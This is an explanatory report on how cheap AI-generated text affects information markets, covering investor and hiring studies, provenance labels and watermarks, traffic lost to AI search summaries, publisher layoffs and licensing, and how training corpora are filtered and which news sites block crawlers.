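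Before the ban, authors who adopted AI published 33.1% more articles than those who didn't. Investors responded less to AI-assisted articles. Trading in a company's shares was 15.6% higher in the ten minutes after a human-written article appeared than in the ten minutes before, compared with an 8.0% increase for AI-assisted articles. AI-assisted articles also drew fewer comments, and the site's editors were less likely to choose them as Editor's Picks. Among AI-assisted articles, those by authors with at least 18 months on the site moved the market more than those by authors who had joined just after ChatGPT's launch.

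The gap suggests that investors could recognize articles with less substance, or at least authors without a track record, but it doesn't prove that they noticed the use of AI. Authors who used AI covered more small and neglected companies, and investors may react differently to any article about such a company.

This wider coverage was useful. At the peak of AI use, coverage by the site's authors rose from roughly 40% to 47% of companies. Shares became 5% to 6% easier to trade by the researchers' measure, and prices responded to news faster. A mediocre article about a company that nobody else had analysed was apparently better than nothing. Akerlof's argument leaves out this benefit because it assumes that cheap goods only compete with better ones.

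*AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found more value in the site's AI-generated articles. When one was very positive about a company, the company's shares rose by an average of 0.35% over the following week and did not fall back. The tone of other articles on the site did not predict returns in this way. The two studies are compatible if investors were too suspicious of AI articles, since a weak reaction on the day of publication would leave more of the price change for later. In that case, some useful machine-assisted work got less attention than it deserved because it resembled the rest, much as good cars are undervalued in Akerlof's market because buyers can't tell them from bad ones.

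Hirshleifer and colleagues also studied WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum where nobody reviews posts before they appear. AI use there accompanied speculation. It tended to rise after surges of buying by small investors, and AI posts preceded heavier trading, larger price swings and more extreme jumps. On Seeking Alpha, where more than 60 editors review every submission, AI use accompanied better-informed trading. Authors there may use pseudonyms, but they have to tell the site who they are and can't have several accounts. Seeking Alpha's users are also wealthier and more experienced than the forum's, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of editing.

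### Applicants whom employers have never met

Easily produced writing did the most damage where buyers knew least about sellers. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short jobs with a price and a written proposal that serves as a cover letter. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024.

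To measure how well a proposal fitted the job, the researchers had a language model score it on nine criteria, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the details of the job post. Criteria about tailoring counted double, and a proposal that nearly copied another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring.

Galdin and Silbert found that before ChatGPT, better-tailored proposals took longer to write, even among proposals by the same worker. Workers who put in this time were also more likely to complete the job successfully if hired. A tailoring score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250. By mid-2024, the same difference in score was worth only about $15, and a high score no longer predicted that the worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the platform's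 own AI tool, the best-tailored ones had taken the least time. Spence's theory predicts that a signal becomes less useful to employers once it no longer takes effort to produce.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the market of 2021 and 2022 without informative proposals. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The combined gains of workers and employers fell by only 1%, partly because workers no longer spent time on proposals and less able workers had lower costs.

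The real market has not visibly collapsed. After ChatGPT's launch, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, but employers filled jobs at 97% of the earlier rate and workers completed them at 99% of the earlier rate. Some damage could be missing from these figures if AI also made weak programmers more productive.

### Which parts of the news resemble each market

The people Campante and colleagues tracked opened nearly five of the newspaper's pages a day. On Freelancer.com, by contrast, over 99.9% of applications came from workers who had never worked for that employer. Past ratings and other visible details explained only about 3% of the differences in ability that Galdin and Silbert estimated. Once proposals no longer indicated ability, employers had little besides price to help them choose.

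Reputation seems to protect an established newspaper, at least among its regular readers. A new outlet, or a freelance reporter writing to an editor for the first time, is more like the job applicant. If cheap text harms journalism by making quality hard to judge, the harm may be mostly that good newcomers never get established. That harm would not appear in existing newspapers' subscription figures.

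Specialist newsletters and trade sites are more like Seeking Alpha. Their readers know the subject and can often find out later whether a writer was right. Investors get some evidence unusually soon, from the share price, so a specialist reputation probably takes longer to build in a subject such as local government.

Reference works combine two of these cases. Readers know Wikipedia as well as they know any newspaper, but its volunteers receive contributions from strangers, as employers receive proposals. Volunteers have to check the substance of these contributions because a model can now supply fluent prose and references. Unlike Seeking Alpha, Wikipedia has no paid editor to review every submission before it appears.

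### Remedies that restore a signal

Most proposed remedies tell readers where a text came from. Readers then have to work out for themselves how reliable that source is.

| Remedy | What it tells a reader about origin | What it leaves unknown about truth |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's brand | Which organization stands behind the text | Whether this article is right, or whether a new owner has lowered the standards |
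| Verified author | That a real, identifiable person put their name to it | Whether that person checked the facts |
| Provenance record | Who issued the file, and which edits the software recorded | Whether the content was true to begin with |
| Watermark | That a particular model probably produced much of the wording | Whether the text is accurate |
| Legally required label | That the publisher says it used AI | Whether the text is accurate, and whether unlabelled text is human-written |

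Brands have the best evidence, although most of it comes from one newspaper. They are also the only remedy in the table that reliably penalizes a publisher for getting facts wrong. But a publication can keep its brand after abandoning the standards that built its reputation, as readers of *VegOut* and *Space Daily* discovered when Brown Brothers bought those publications.

An author's name is easier to fake. Russell and colleagues found a newspaper, *Argonaut*, made up entirely of AI-generated articles credited to invented reporters. Seeking Alpha's rules suggest a better arrangement, in which the platform checks who an author is and allows each person one account, so that even a pseudonymous author has a track record to lose. Verification still can't guarantee the origin of everything in an article. Russell and colleagues note that reporters who write their own articles may unknowingly quote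 people who used a model to compose their answers.

Loth and colleagues recommend provenance records, such as those defined by the C2PA standard. A camera or editing program attaches a history to a file and signs it cryptographically, so anyone can check whether the file has changed since. This works better for photographs than for text, because copying a paragraph into a new page doesn't copy the record. A content farm can also sign its own articles. For text, the main benefit is that it's harder for impostors to pass off their work as a known newspaper's.

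A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model slightly favours one half. Ordinary text takes about 50% of its words from the favoured halves. If watermarked text takes 70%, a passage of 200 words contains 140 favoured words instead of 100, which is 5.7 standard deviations above chance. In a comment of 25 words, the same preference adds only five favoured words, or two standard deviations, and a few in every hundred human-written comments would match that by luck. Paraphrasing with another model can remove the pattern, and people who run a model on their own computers can switch the watermark off, so the absence of a watermark is almost no evidence of who wrote a text.

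Labels depend on publishers' honesty, and readers may penalize publishers for being honest. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or a nearly identical AI image. Some people also saw a photo credit or an AI label under the picture. Of those who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47% thought it was AI-generated. Adding the credit reduced this only to 43%.

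The researchers then offered everyone the publisher's newsletter. Between 36.5% and 39.3% of each group signed up, so neither the AI image nor the label made much difference on average. But people who believed the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, even if it was real. Adena and colleagues conclude that the belief itself reduces demand. That is plausible, but they asked about the picture only after people had decided on the newsletter, and they could not assign beliefs at random. People who disliked the publisher may have been more likely to suspect that the picture was AI-generated.

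Zhu and Molnar found a clearer penalty for personal messages in an experiment with over 1,300 Americans. One of them describes it in Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*. People judged AI-generated messages, such as an apology, more harshly when they knew AI had written them. When the messages had no label, most people didn't suspect AI. *AI-Generated Content in Cross-Domain Applications* (2025) describes the same dilemma for news, where a label can make even an accurate article less credible. A publisher that hides its use of AI avoids this loss of credibility unless somebody finds out, which may be one reason disclosure is rare in American newspapers.

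Partial labelling can also mislead. Suppose 24 of every 100 pages are machine-written or machine-edited and publishers label 30% of those. About 93 pages then have no label, and about 17 of them were written or edited by a machine. A reader who assumed that no machine was involved in the unlabelled pages would be wrong nearly one time in five.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of generative systems to mark their output, including text, in a form that software can detect, with an exception for tools that only help with standard editing. It also requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set both requirements to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks, so the deadline for those systems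 depends on the amended text of the Act.

Publishers don't have to disclose AI-generated text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper whose editor checks a machine-drafted weather report can therefore publish it without a label, but a content farm must label text that nobody has read. This rule comes closer to separating reliable from unreliable text than a rule about authorship would, because it depends on whether someone is responsible for the text. But a content farm can name an editor who reads nothing, and a regulator would then have to show that no real review took place.

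## Whether reliable producers are losing income and leaving

Even a publisher that readers fully trust can go out of business if they stop visiting. In the earlier example, a reliable article no longer covers its cost once AI answers take 40% of the visits that earn money. Researchers have measured lost visits fairly well. They know less about lost income, and very little about how much reporting has disappeared as a result.

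### Clicks that AI summaries replace

In May 2024, Google began showing all its American users AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above their search results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults who let researchers record their browsing in March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced a summary. Participants clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

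These figures don't prove that the summaries reduced clicks, because Google shows summaries for particular kinds of search. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg is likely to get a summary, but might not have clicked on anything anyway. The gap remained when the researchers allowed for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits. But they collected the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some people may never have seen the summary the researchers found.

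*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) avoids both problems by using a randomized experiment. Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026, which hid the summaries from 374 people but not from 396 others. On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it averaged 0.38 clicks to outside websites, 38% fewer than the 0.61 for those who couldn't. On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups behaved almost identically. People with summaries did not search more often and were no more satisfied with the results. In an article with slightly revised figures, Agarwal and Sen add that the remaining visitors stayed no longer on the sites, although Google has claimed that summaries send publishers better visitors.

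The 38% drop applies only to searches with a summary, which made up about 42% of the total. Without summaries, people would have made roughly 0.63 clicks per search overall. Summaries reduced this average by about 0.10 (0.23 clicks per search on 42% of searches), so total clicks to outside sites fell by about 15%. The loss could be larger for some publishers, since the experiment covered only desktop computers and the draft doesn't separate news from other searches. It could also grow if more searches move to Google's conversational AI Mode. A third group, whom the extension redirected there, clicked through to publishers much less, but so many of them dropped out that the comparison is only suggestive.

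### What Wikipedia lost

Google introduced AI search summaries in the United States months before the European Union. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this delay to estimate the summaries' effect on Wikipedia. It compares monthly visits from search engines to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the same articles in German. About 40% of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German edition live in countries that did not yet have the summaries by default.

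After May 2024, average search visits to an English article fell from 4,222 a month to 3,559, which is 84.3% of the earlier level. Visits to the German versions fell to 89.2% of theirs. If the English articles would otherwise have followed the German ones, the summaries left them with

0.843 / 0.892 = 0.945

of the search visits they would have had, a loss of about 5.5%. A similar comparison with French gives 4.8%. More than two-thirds of the English decline also happened in German, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the effect look almost three times as large.

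The estimate assumes that nothing else changed in one language but not the other. If English speakers took up chatbots faster than Germans in 2024, chatbots, not Google's summaries, would have caused some of the loss. In a test of this assumption, the result stayed clearly negative only while such differences were at most 40% as large as the biggest change seen before the launch. A comparison with Japanese articles, over a shorter period, put the loss at 16.5%. We can be fairly confident that Wikipedia lost visits, but less confident about how many. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, their search visits fell by about 13%, close to the 15% implied by the experiment.

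Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that Wikipedia lost about 100 million visits a month. Wikipedia carries no advertisements, but they calculate that a site with typical advertising would have earned $0.9 million to $3.1 million from those visits, or 0.9 to 3.1 cents per visit. The per-visit figure is useful for judging what AI companies would have to pay.

### Publishers' traffic in 2026

News publishers have reported much larger losses than Wikipedia has. Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice as steeply as in the previous year. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports these figures from the analytics company Chartbeat. If the previous year's fall was 20%, these publishers kept slightly less than half of their July 2024 search traffic.

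Summaries like those in the experiment can't explain all of this. Even if they had spread from no searches to 42% of searches within that year, they would have removed about 15% of clicks. The rest could come from AI Mode, from people asking a chatbot instead of searching, from changes in Google's ranking or from a quieter news year. Tobitt (2026), in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, reports that search traffic fell by a third in the year to November 2025 but was only 21% lower than in May 2023. Traffic must therefore have risen by about 18% between May 2023 and November 2024, so some of the later fall only reversed that rise.

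Total traffic has held up better than search traffic. Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* shows that page views from Google Search fell 34% in the year to December 2025, while average weekly page views from all sources fell about 6% between 2024 and 2025. The total can fall much less than search traffic because search is only one source of readers. If search supplies a fifth of a publisher's page views, losing a third of that traffic reduces the total by about 7%. Chatbots supplied less than 1% of page views, too few to make up the difference.

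More recent figures look worse. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that visits to top American news sites were 30% lower in August 2026 than in November 2024. But November 2024 included a presidential election, and August is usually quiet for news.

The losses also vary a lot between publishers. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that search referrals fell over two years by 60% for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, but by only 22% for those with more than 100,000. A small site that relied on search for half of its readers would have lost 30% of its traffic, while a large site that relied on search for a fifth would have lost about 4%. *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a worst case, in which DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told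 the British competition regulator that its click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89%. By contrast, a survey of premium publishers cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found a median fall of 10% in Google referrals over eight weeks in mid-2025.

### From lost visits to lost reporting

American newspapers were cutting jobs long before ChatGPT. The Pew Research Center estimated that they employed about 71,000 newsroom staff in 2008 and 31,000 in 2020. Advertising had moved to search engines and social media, and classified advertisements to free websites. A round of layoffs in 2026 is therefore evidence of an AI effect only if the cuts are larger than expected from the earlier trend or fall on different outlets.

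A good test would rank outlets by their exposure to AI search summaries, using the share of their readers who came from search before May 2024 and how often searches on their subjects now produce a summary. A health-advice site would rank high, and a local sports site with a loyal following would rank low. If AI answers are causing newsrooms to shrink, the number of original stories should have fallen further at the more exposed outlets, and the gap should have opened only after the summaries appeared. The evidence so far is mostly individual companies' accounts of their own layoffs.

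*Business Insider* is the clearest case because the company itself connects falling traffic to lost income and jobs. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff* that the company cut 21% of its staff in May 2025 and announced a further cut of about 25% in December 2026. The chief executive, Christian Baesler, told employees that search and social platforms were sending less reliable traffic and that AI was answering more questions directly. His predecessor had said that 70% of the business was sensitive to swings in traffic.

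But AI can't be the only cause of publishers' falling traffic. *Business Insider*'s search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. That period began seven months before ChatGPT's launch and two years before Google's AI summaries. Executives may also prefer to blame technology over their own decisions. Clarkson-Bennett (2026) argues in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* that AI is not the root cause of publishers' problems, because they have also been losing readers who came directly or searched for them by name. However, Chartbeat's publishers reported growth in direct visits in the latest year (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*), so the loss of loyal readers may affect only some publishers.

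McClatchy, which owns 29 American daily newspapers, is harder to interpret. It laid off more than 90 journalists in September 2026, and a person close to the decision told the New York Times that the reason was business performance, not AI. In November, executives told staff that visitors had fallen 39% in a year and paying digital subscribers 17% (Keierleber, 2026, *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*). McClatchy also has heavy debts, and a hedge fund has owned it since 2020.

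McClatchy then launched four lifestyle sites with AI-generated articles and sponsored content, and executives told employees that its traditional local journalism was no longer a viable business. In the earlier example, a trusted outlet makes more money by giving up reporting once it loses more than a quarter of its visits. McClatchy has not given up its newspapers, but it is putting new investment into cheaper text, and a count of newspaper closures would miss this kind of exit.

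### AI answers or cheap competitors?

Machine-written sites could also be taking publishers' readers, but then people would click on search results as often as before, just on different sites. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, total clicks fell, as would be expected if AI answers were replacing visits.

The farms' known traffic also looks too small to explain the losses. DoubleVerify counted 834 million advertising requests in September 2026. That would be about 160 million page views, at the average of 5.2 advertisements per page that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan use. Chartbeat's publishers received about 31 billion page views a month in 2025, nearly 200 times as many. DoubleVerify measures only part of the advertising market, and farms may do more damage in particular feeds or languages, such as French. Still, there is much stronger evidence that free-riding by AI answers causes lost visits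 than that the lemons problem does.

### Producers who were never paid

Volunteers can also stop contributing. Programmers answer each other's questions without pay on Stack Overflow, and AI developers have trained models on those answers. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared the site with similar forums in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with mathematics forums, whose questions early versions of ChatGPT answered badly. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen 25% relative to these forums.

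Experienced users cut back on posting about as much as new ones, and readers' votes showed no significant change in the average quality of posts, so the lost posts were not just beginners' questions or duplicates. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead of posting, the answer stays in a private conversation where other programmers and web crawlers can't find it.

The decline continued, and by May 2025 Stack Overflow was getting about as few new questions a month as in 2009, soon after its launch, according to the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*. The number was already falling before ChatGPT, and the comparison with other forums covers only the first six months after ChatGPT's release, so we don't know how much of the later decline is due to AI. Even so, Stack Overflow is the best example of a source of public knowledge shrinking because people could get answers from a model.

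Other volunteer sites have done better. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a 2026 study of Reddit in which communities exposed to Google's summaries gained comments and commenters, possibly because the summaries often link to Reddit. They also cite research that found readership fell after ChatGPT's launch for Wikipedia articles that resembled its output, but found weaker evidence that editing fell. People may keep contributing to a site if they enjoy the company or care about the subject, even when others no longer need it for quick answers.

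### What AI companies pay, and to whom

Licensing payments could replace some of the lost income, but at present they tend to go to the producers who have lost the least. Şimşek's *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI* finds that licensing deals are concentrated among large publishers with lawyers and bargaining power, while most small, local and independent outlets have no such deals. The smallest sites have lost the largest share of their search traffic, according to Chartbeat.

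The amounts can be substantial for a large publisher. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, nearly 1% of the Times's revenue. At 0.9 to 3.1 cents per visit, $20 million equals the advertising income from at least 650 million visits. At the same rates, a local site with 5,000 page views a day would earn $16,000 to $56,000 a year from advertising. Losing 30% of its traffic would cost it $5,000 to $17,000 a year, which is serious for the site but hardly enough to justify paying a lawyer to negotiate compensation.

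A deal with one AI company also doesn't make up for visits lost to another. Axel Springer, which owns *Business Insider*, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in December 2023 that included *Business Insider*'s articles. *Business Insider* has since announced two large cuts, and a main reason was the loss of search traffic. Most search traffic comes from Google, which was running licensing pilots and payment tests in October 2026.

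An AI company that pays for the articles it uses may pay a site that rewrote a story rather than whoever discovered the news, because copyright protects an article's wording but not its facts. In *Who really pays to produce information?*, Pearce describes a test in which Aengus Bridgman and Taylor Owen asked four chatbots with web access about specific Canadian news articles. The answers covered enough of the reporting to replace the original in 54% to 81% of cases, but named the outlet that published it in only 1% to 16%. The chatbots covered paywalled articles almost as often as free ones, usually because they found free versions of the same story elsewhere.

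Payment per crawl has the same weakness. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, began testing a system in July 2025 that lets a site charge crawlers for each page they request. The right price depends on how many answers the AI company uses the page for, which the publisher can't see and has to guess. In the experiment, each summary removed about 0.23 clicks, worth 0.2 to 0.7 cents in advertising. If one crawled page were the only source for 1,000 summaries, its publisher would have to charge $2 to $7 for that crawl to make up the lost income.

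Paying for each use would fix that if the AI company reported its use honestly. Agarwal and Sen argue that payment per citation would still leave out much of what a visit is worth, because visitors may subscribe, return or get to know the publisher's name. They also doubt that letting publishers opt out would bring visits back. Google could still summarize other sites, and the publisher that opted out would still lose most of the clicks.

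The largest known payment went to authors and book publishers. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and the settlement got final approval in July 2026, according to the Rio Times (2026) in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. It covers roughly half a million books at about $3,000 each, before legal fees. The court had ruled that training on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies was not. The settlement therefore compensates for the piracy and creates no continuing income. If Anthropic buys an author's next book, the author has no claim to a second payment under that ruling. Newspaper reporters get nothing from the settlement.

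Public subsidy can reach small producers without a separate negotiation for each one. Pearce, a former newspaper reporter who works on such proposals in California, favours tax credits for employing journalists. In the article example, a credit covering a quarter of the reporting cost would reduce it from 6 to 4.5, so the article could lose 55% of its paying visits to AI answers before it lost money, up from 40%. A content farm without reporters would receive nothing. But a credit for salaries wouldn't depend on whether the reporting is accurate, and Pearce points out that subsidizing journalism indirectly subsidizes the AI companies that use it for free. A levy on AI companies, one of the options Şimşek lists, could fund the credit and offset that indirect subsidy.

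### Two designs for paying creators

Many publishers want stronger property rights, so that AI companies have to buy what they now take. Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Market Design for AI* that this would still leave creators with too little reason to do good work, because in their model a dominant AI company can hold down the price.

A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose each unit of effort a writer puts into an article is worth 10 to the AI company, and e units cost the writer e²/2. The ideal amount of effort is 10 units, where one more would cost as much as it is worth. If the company offers a price p per unit, the writer supplies p units, and the company's profit is

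(10 − p) × p.

This is largest when p is 5, so the writer makes only half of the worthwhile effort, although nobody copies anything without paying.

In Dai and colleagues' full model, the shortfall is worst for the most original creators, because the company prefers material that is typical of what it needs to represent. They call this the "originality penalty". It would hurt journalism, where the only report of a council meeting is valuable because nothing else resembles it. The penalty may not apply to retrieval, because a chatbot answering a question about that meeting needs the one page that describes it. Abu-Fadel quotes Ezra Eeman of the news publishers' association WAN-IFRA, who sees this as a possible advantage for small local outlets.

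Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that collectively bargains for all creators and divides the money according to what each contributes. In the simplified version, it could pay writers the full 10 for each extra unit of effort and settle the company's share through a fixed fee, which wouldn't change how hard anyone worked. Small outlets could join without negotiating their own deals. But the proposal assumes the intermediary knows how much effort each creator made and what that effort was worth. A real one would have to distinguish original reporting from a competent rewrite, a problem buyers of text already have.

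Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, tries to avoid part of that problem. In this model, a platform pays creators extra without knowing whether they used AI. An item on a given topic earns an amount proportional to

(p/q)^α,

where p is the amount of interest in the topic, q is the amount of content about it, and α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, an item on a topic with four times as much interest as content earns four times as much as one on a topic where the proportions are reversed. AI content costs nothing to make, but its users can't choose where it lands, so it floods some topics and leaves others short. Extra payments that depend on the topic and on what else is available can then encourage people to make valuable content themselves, and the platform earns more because its audience finds more to like.

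Two of the assumptions fit content farms badly. A farm can tell a language model what to write about, as Demand Media told its writers. The other assumption is that all items on the same topic are equally good, so an invented account of a neglected council meeting would earn the same bonus as a true one, at a fraction of the cost. Without a check on accuracy, a scheme that rewards scarcity could pay farms to move into the subjects where readers have the fewest other sources for comparison.

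## What reaches the training data

Whether a page enters a training corpus depends on choices that publishers and developers make after the page goes online.

### From a web page to a corpus

A model can learn from a local newspaper's report on a council meeting only if a crawler has copied it. Many pages are never copied, because each Common Crawl release covers only part of the web and Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt.

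A program then extracts the article from the page's code and discards menus and advertisements. The choice of program affects how much text remains. *AICC* (2025) compares two corpora that went through identical filters and differed only in how the developers had extracted the text. After filtering, the corpus extracted with a language model had 372 billion tokens, while the one extracted with a conventional program had 317 billion. A developer can therefore lose about 15% of the usable text because of the extraction program rather than the quality of the text.

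Next, the developer removes copies. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a dataset that began as 184.9 billion documents from 12 years of Common Crawl. Removing exact copies left 41.4 billion. Many of the copies probably exist only because Common Crawl visits the same pages repeatedly. Most developers also remove near-copies, and some search for passages that recur in otherwise different pages. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) mentions a drop-down menu of month names that appeared 156,000 times.

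Removing duplicates from training data doesn't necessarily keep the original. If 30 sites reprint a newspaper's council report word for word, the one copy that remains may not be the newspaper's. Reworded versions may all remain too.

Quality filters come next. FineWeb, a public dataset that the company Hugging Face built from Common Crawl, holds about 15 trillion tokens. *GneissWeb* (2025) lists its filtering steps, which include a blocklist of adult sites, a language test and rules against repetitive text. A stricter version called FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages that a scoring program rates as educational, which leaves 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9% of FineWeb. The council report could easily fail this test even if every word is accurate, because a vote on parking charges has little educational value.

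Finally, the developer decides how much of each source to use, and may repeat high-scoring pages, as the Olmo 3 developers did. Other developers reuse datasets that someone else has already filtered, so the choice of filter can affect models that other people train years later. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a model trained on about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them from the web. Its developers took the web text mainly from FineWeb-Edu and an older collection called DCLM-Baseline. They relied on those projects' filters and did not remove pages that appear in both datasets.

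Some developers avoid most of the web. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or under an open licence. Using only such text reduces the legal risk but leaves out any newspaper that reserves its copyright.

All these figures come from developers who publish their methods. The leading AI companies do not publish their training corpora, the share of pages their filters reject or the weight they give to licensed news. When Cloudflare asked for reports of which pages a company had made available for training, no major operator offered them, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check directly whether the training mix has become worse for the models that most people use.

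### What a filter does to the machine-written share

Suppose 24% of the pages in a crawl are machine-written, close to the estimate for August 2026. Suppose also that a filter removes 80% of the machine-written pages and 10% of the human-written ones. Of every 100 pages crawled, 4.8 machine-written and 68.4 human-written pages remain, so the machine-written share falls to 6.6%.

In general, if m is the machine-written share before filtering, a the fraction of machine-written pages that the filter keeps and b the fraction of human-written pages that it keeps, the share afterwards is

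m × a / (m × a + (1 − m) × b).

A filter's effect on the machine-written share of the data depends only on the ratio between the fraction of machine text it keeps and the fraction of human text it keeps. A filter that discards nine-tenths of each leaves that share unchanged, and a strict filter that keeps a slightly larger fraction of the machine text raises it.

| Machine-written pages kept | Human-written pages kept | Machine-written share afterwards |
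|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 6.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 24% |
| 15% | 10% | 32% |

The large cuts that developers report are therefore weak evidence about machine-written text. FineWeb's published steps include no test for who or what wrote a page. Getting a result like the one in the first row would probably require a dedicated detector, and the accurate ones take a lot of computing power to run on billions of pages.

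The examples used to train many quality filters give some reason to expect the last row instead. *Data Caricatures* (2025) describes 16 filters, including one trained to distinguish Wikipedia and books from ordinary web pages. Others, such as FineWeb-Edu's, were trained on scores that a language model assigned. Language models easily write smooth, encyclopedic prose, so a filter that gives this style high scores may rank their text above a hurried report by someone who attended the meeting.

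*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that FineWeb-Edu's filter gave web pages higher scores after they were rephrased in the style of Wikipedia. People who scored a sample of pages by the same criteria as the language model gave them 0.77 points less on average than the model did, on a scale from 0 to 5. A page needs a score of 3 to enter FineWeb-Edu, so a gap of that size could decide whether many pages get in. But the researchers chose pages whose scores had changed most after rephrasing, so the gap on typical pages is probably smaller. They also tested a style that human writers can use too, and did not measure how much machine-written text passes the filter.

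A more reassuring result has the same weakness. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found no decline in the educational quality of FineWeb. The share of its text that scored at least 3 rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then. The web may have become more educational, or more pages may now have the style that the scoring program rates highly.

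One way to avoid such preferences is to rely less on models, which is why Index SLM cleaned most of its corpus with hand-written rules. But rules about length and repetition can't detect a good explanation, and fluent machine-written text passes them easily.

Few filters assess whether a page is true. *CORTEX* (2026) compares its own method with four others, at least two of which do not assess factual accuracy. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studies junk pages that some site owners deliberately serve to crawlers. It estimates that FineWeb's filters let through about 3% of one kind of these pages, and warns that filters for surface quality do not check whether content is correct.

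The developers of JoyAI-LLM Flash adapted a language model to score each document on several qualities, including factual accuracy. Such a model can probably catch a page that contradicts a well-known fact. But unless it looks things up, it can't check how a council voted last week, so a true report of the vote and an invented one would look equally plausible.

Developers might also filter less in future. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that with enough computing, a model trained on raw Common Crawl text should overtake one trained on filtered text. The projected computing needed is up to 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 100,000 times the largest amount in Ettinger and colleagues' comparison of open models, so filtering should remain worthwhile for some time. The experiments used text from before 2023, which contained very little machine-written material, so the results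 may not apply to a recent crawl.

### Who refuses the crawlers

Filters can only choose among the pages that crawlers have copied, and publishers with a good record for accuracy are the most likely to disallow crawling. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses news outlets. In May 2025, 60.0% of the reputable sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so was 23% in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its crawler GPTBot, and had reached 50% by January 2024.

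A site that disallowed "at least one" crawler could have disallowed any of 63, some of which fetch pages for users instead of collecting training data. Whether a site disallowed Common Crawl's crawler is a better guide to what open datasets will contain. About 48% of the reputable sites and 3% of the misinformation sites did.

Some sites also block crawlers directly, regardless of their robots.txt rules. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested pages under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused. For an older Anthropic crawler, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. So misinformation sites are not quite as open as their robots.txt files suggest, although some of their owners may not realize that a hosting or security service is blocking crawlers for them.

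Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined the million most visited websites, using data from Google's Chrome browser. In August and September 2025, 10.6% of them blocked GPTBot completely, as did a quarter of the top thousand. The rate was only 4% for shopping sites, which gain from being widely known. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared blocking by 3,668 news outlets with the outlets' ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check.

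| News outlets | Share that disallow GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

The two ratings probably overlap, since an outlet that checks its facts is more likely to be rated neutral. The table therefore can't show whether political position has a separate effect. Both studies also depend on the same organization's ratings, which are human judgements and mostly cover English-language outlets.

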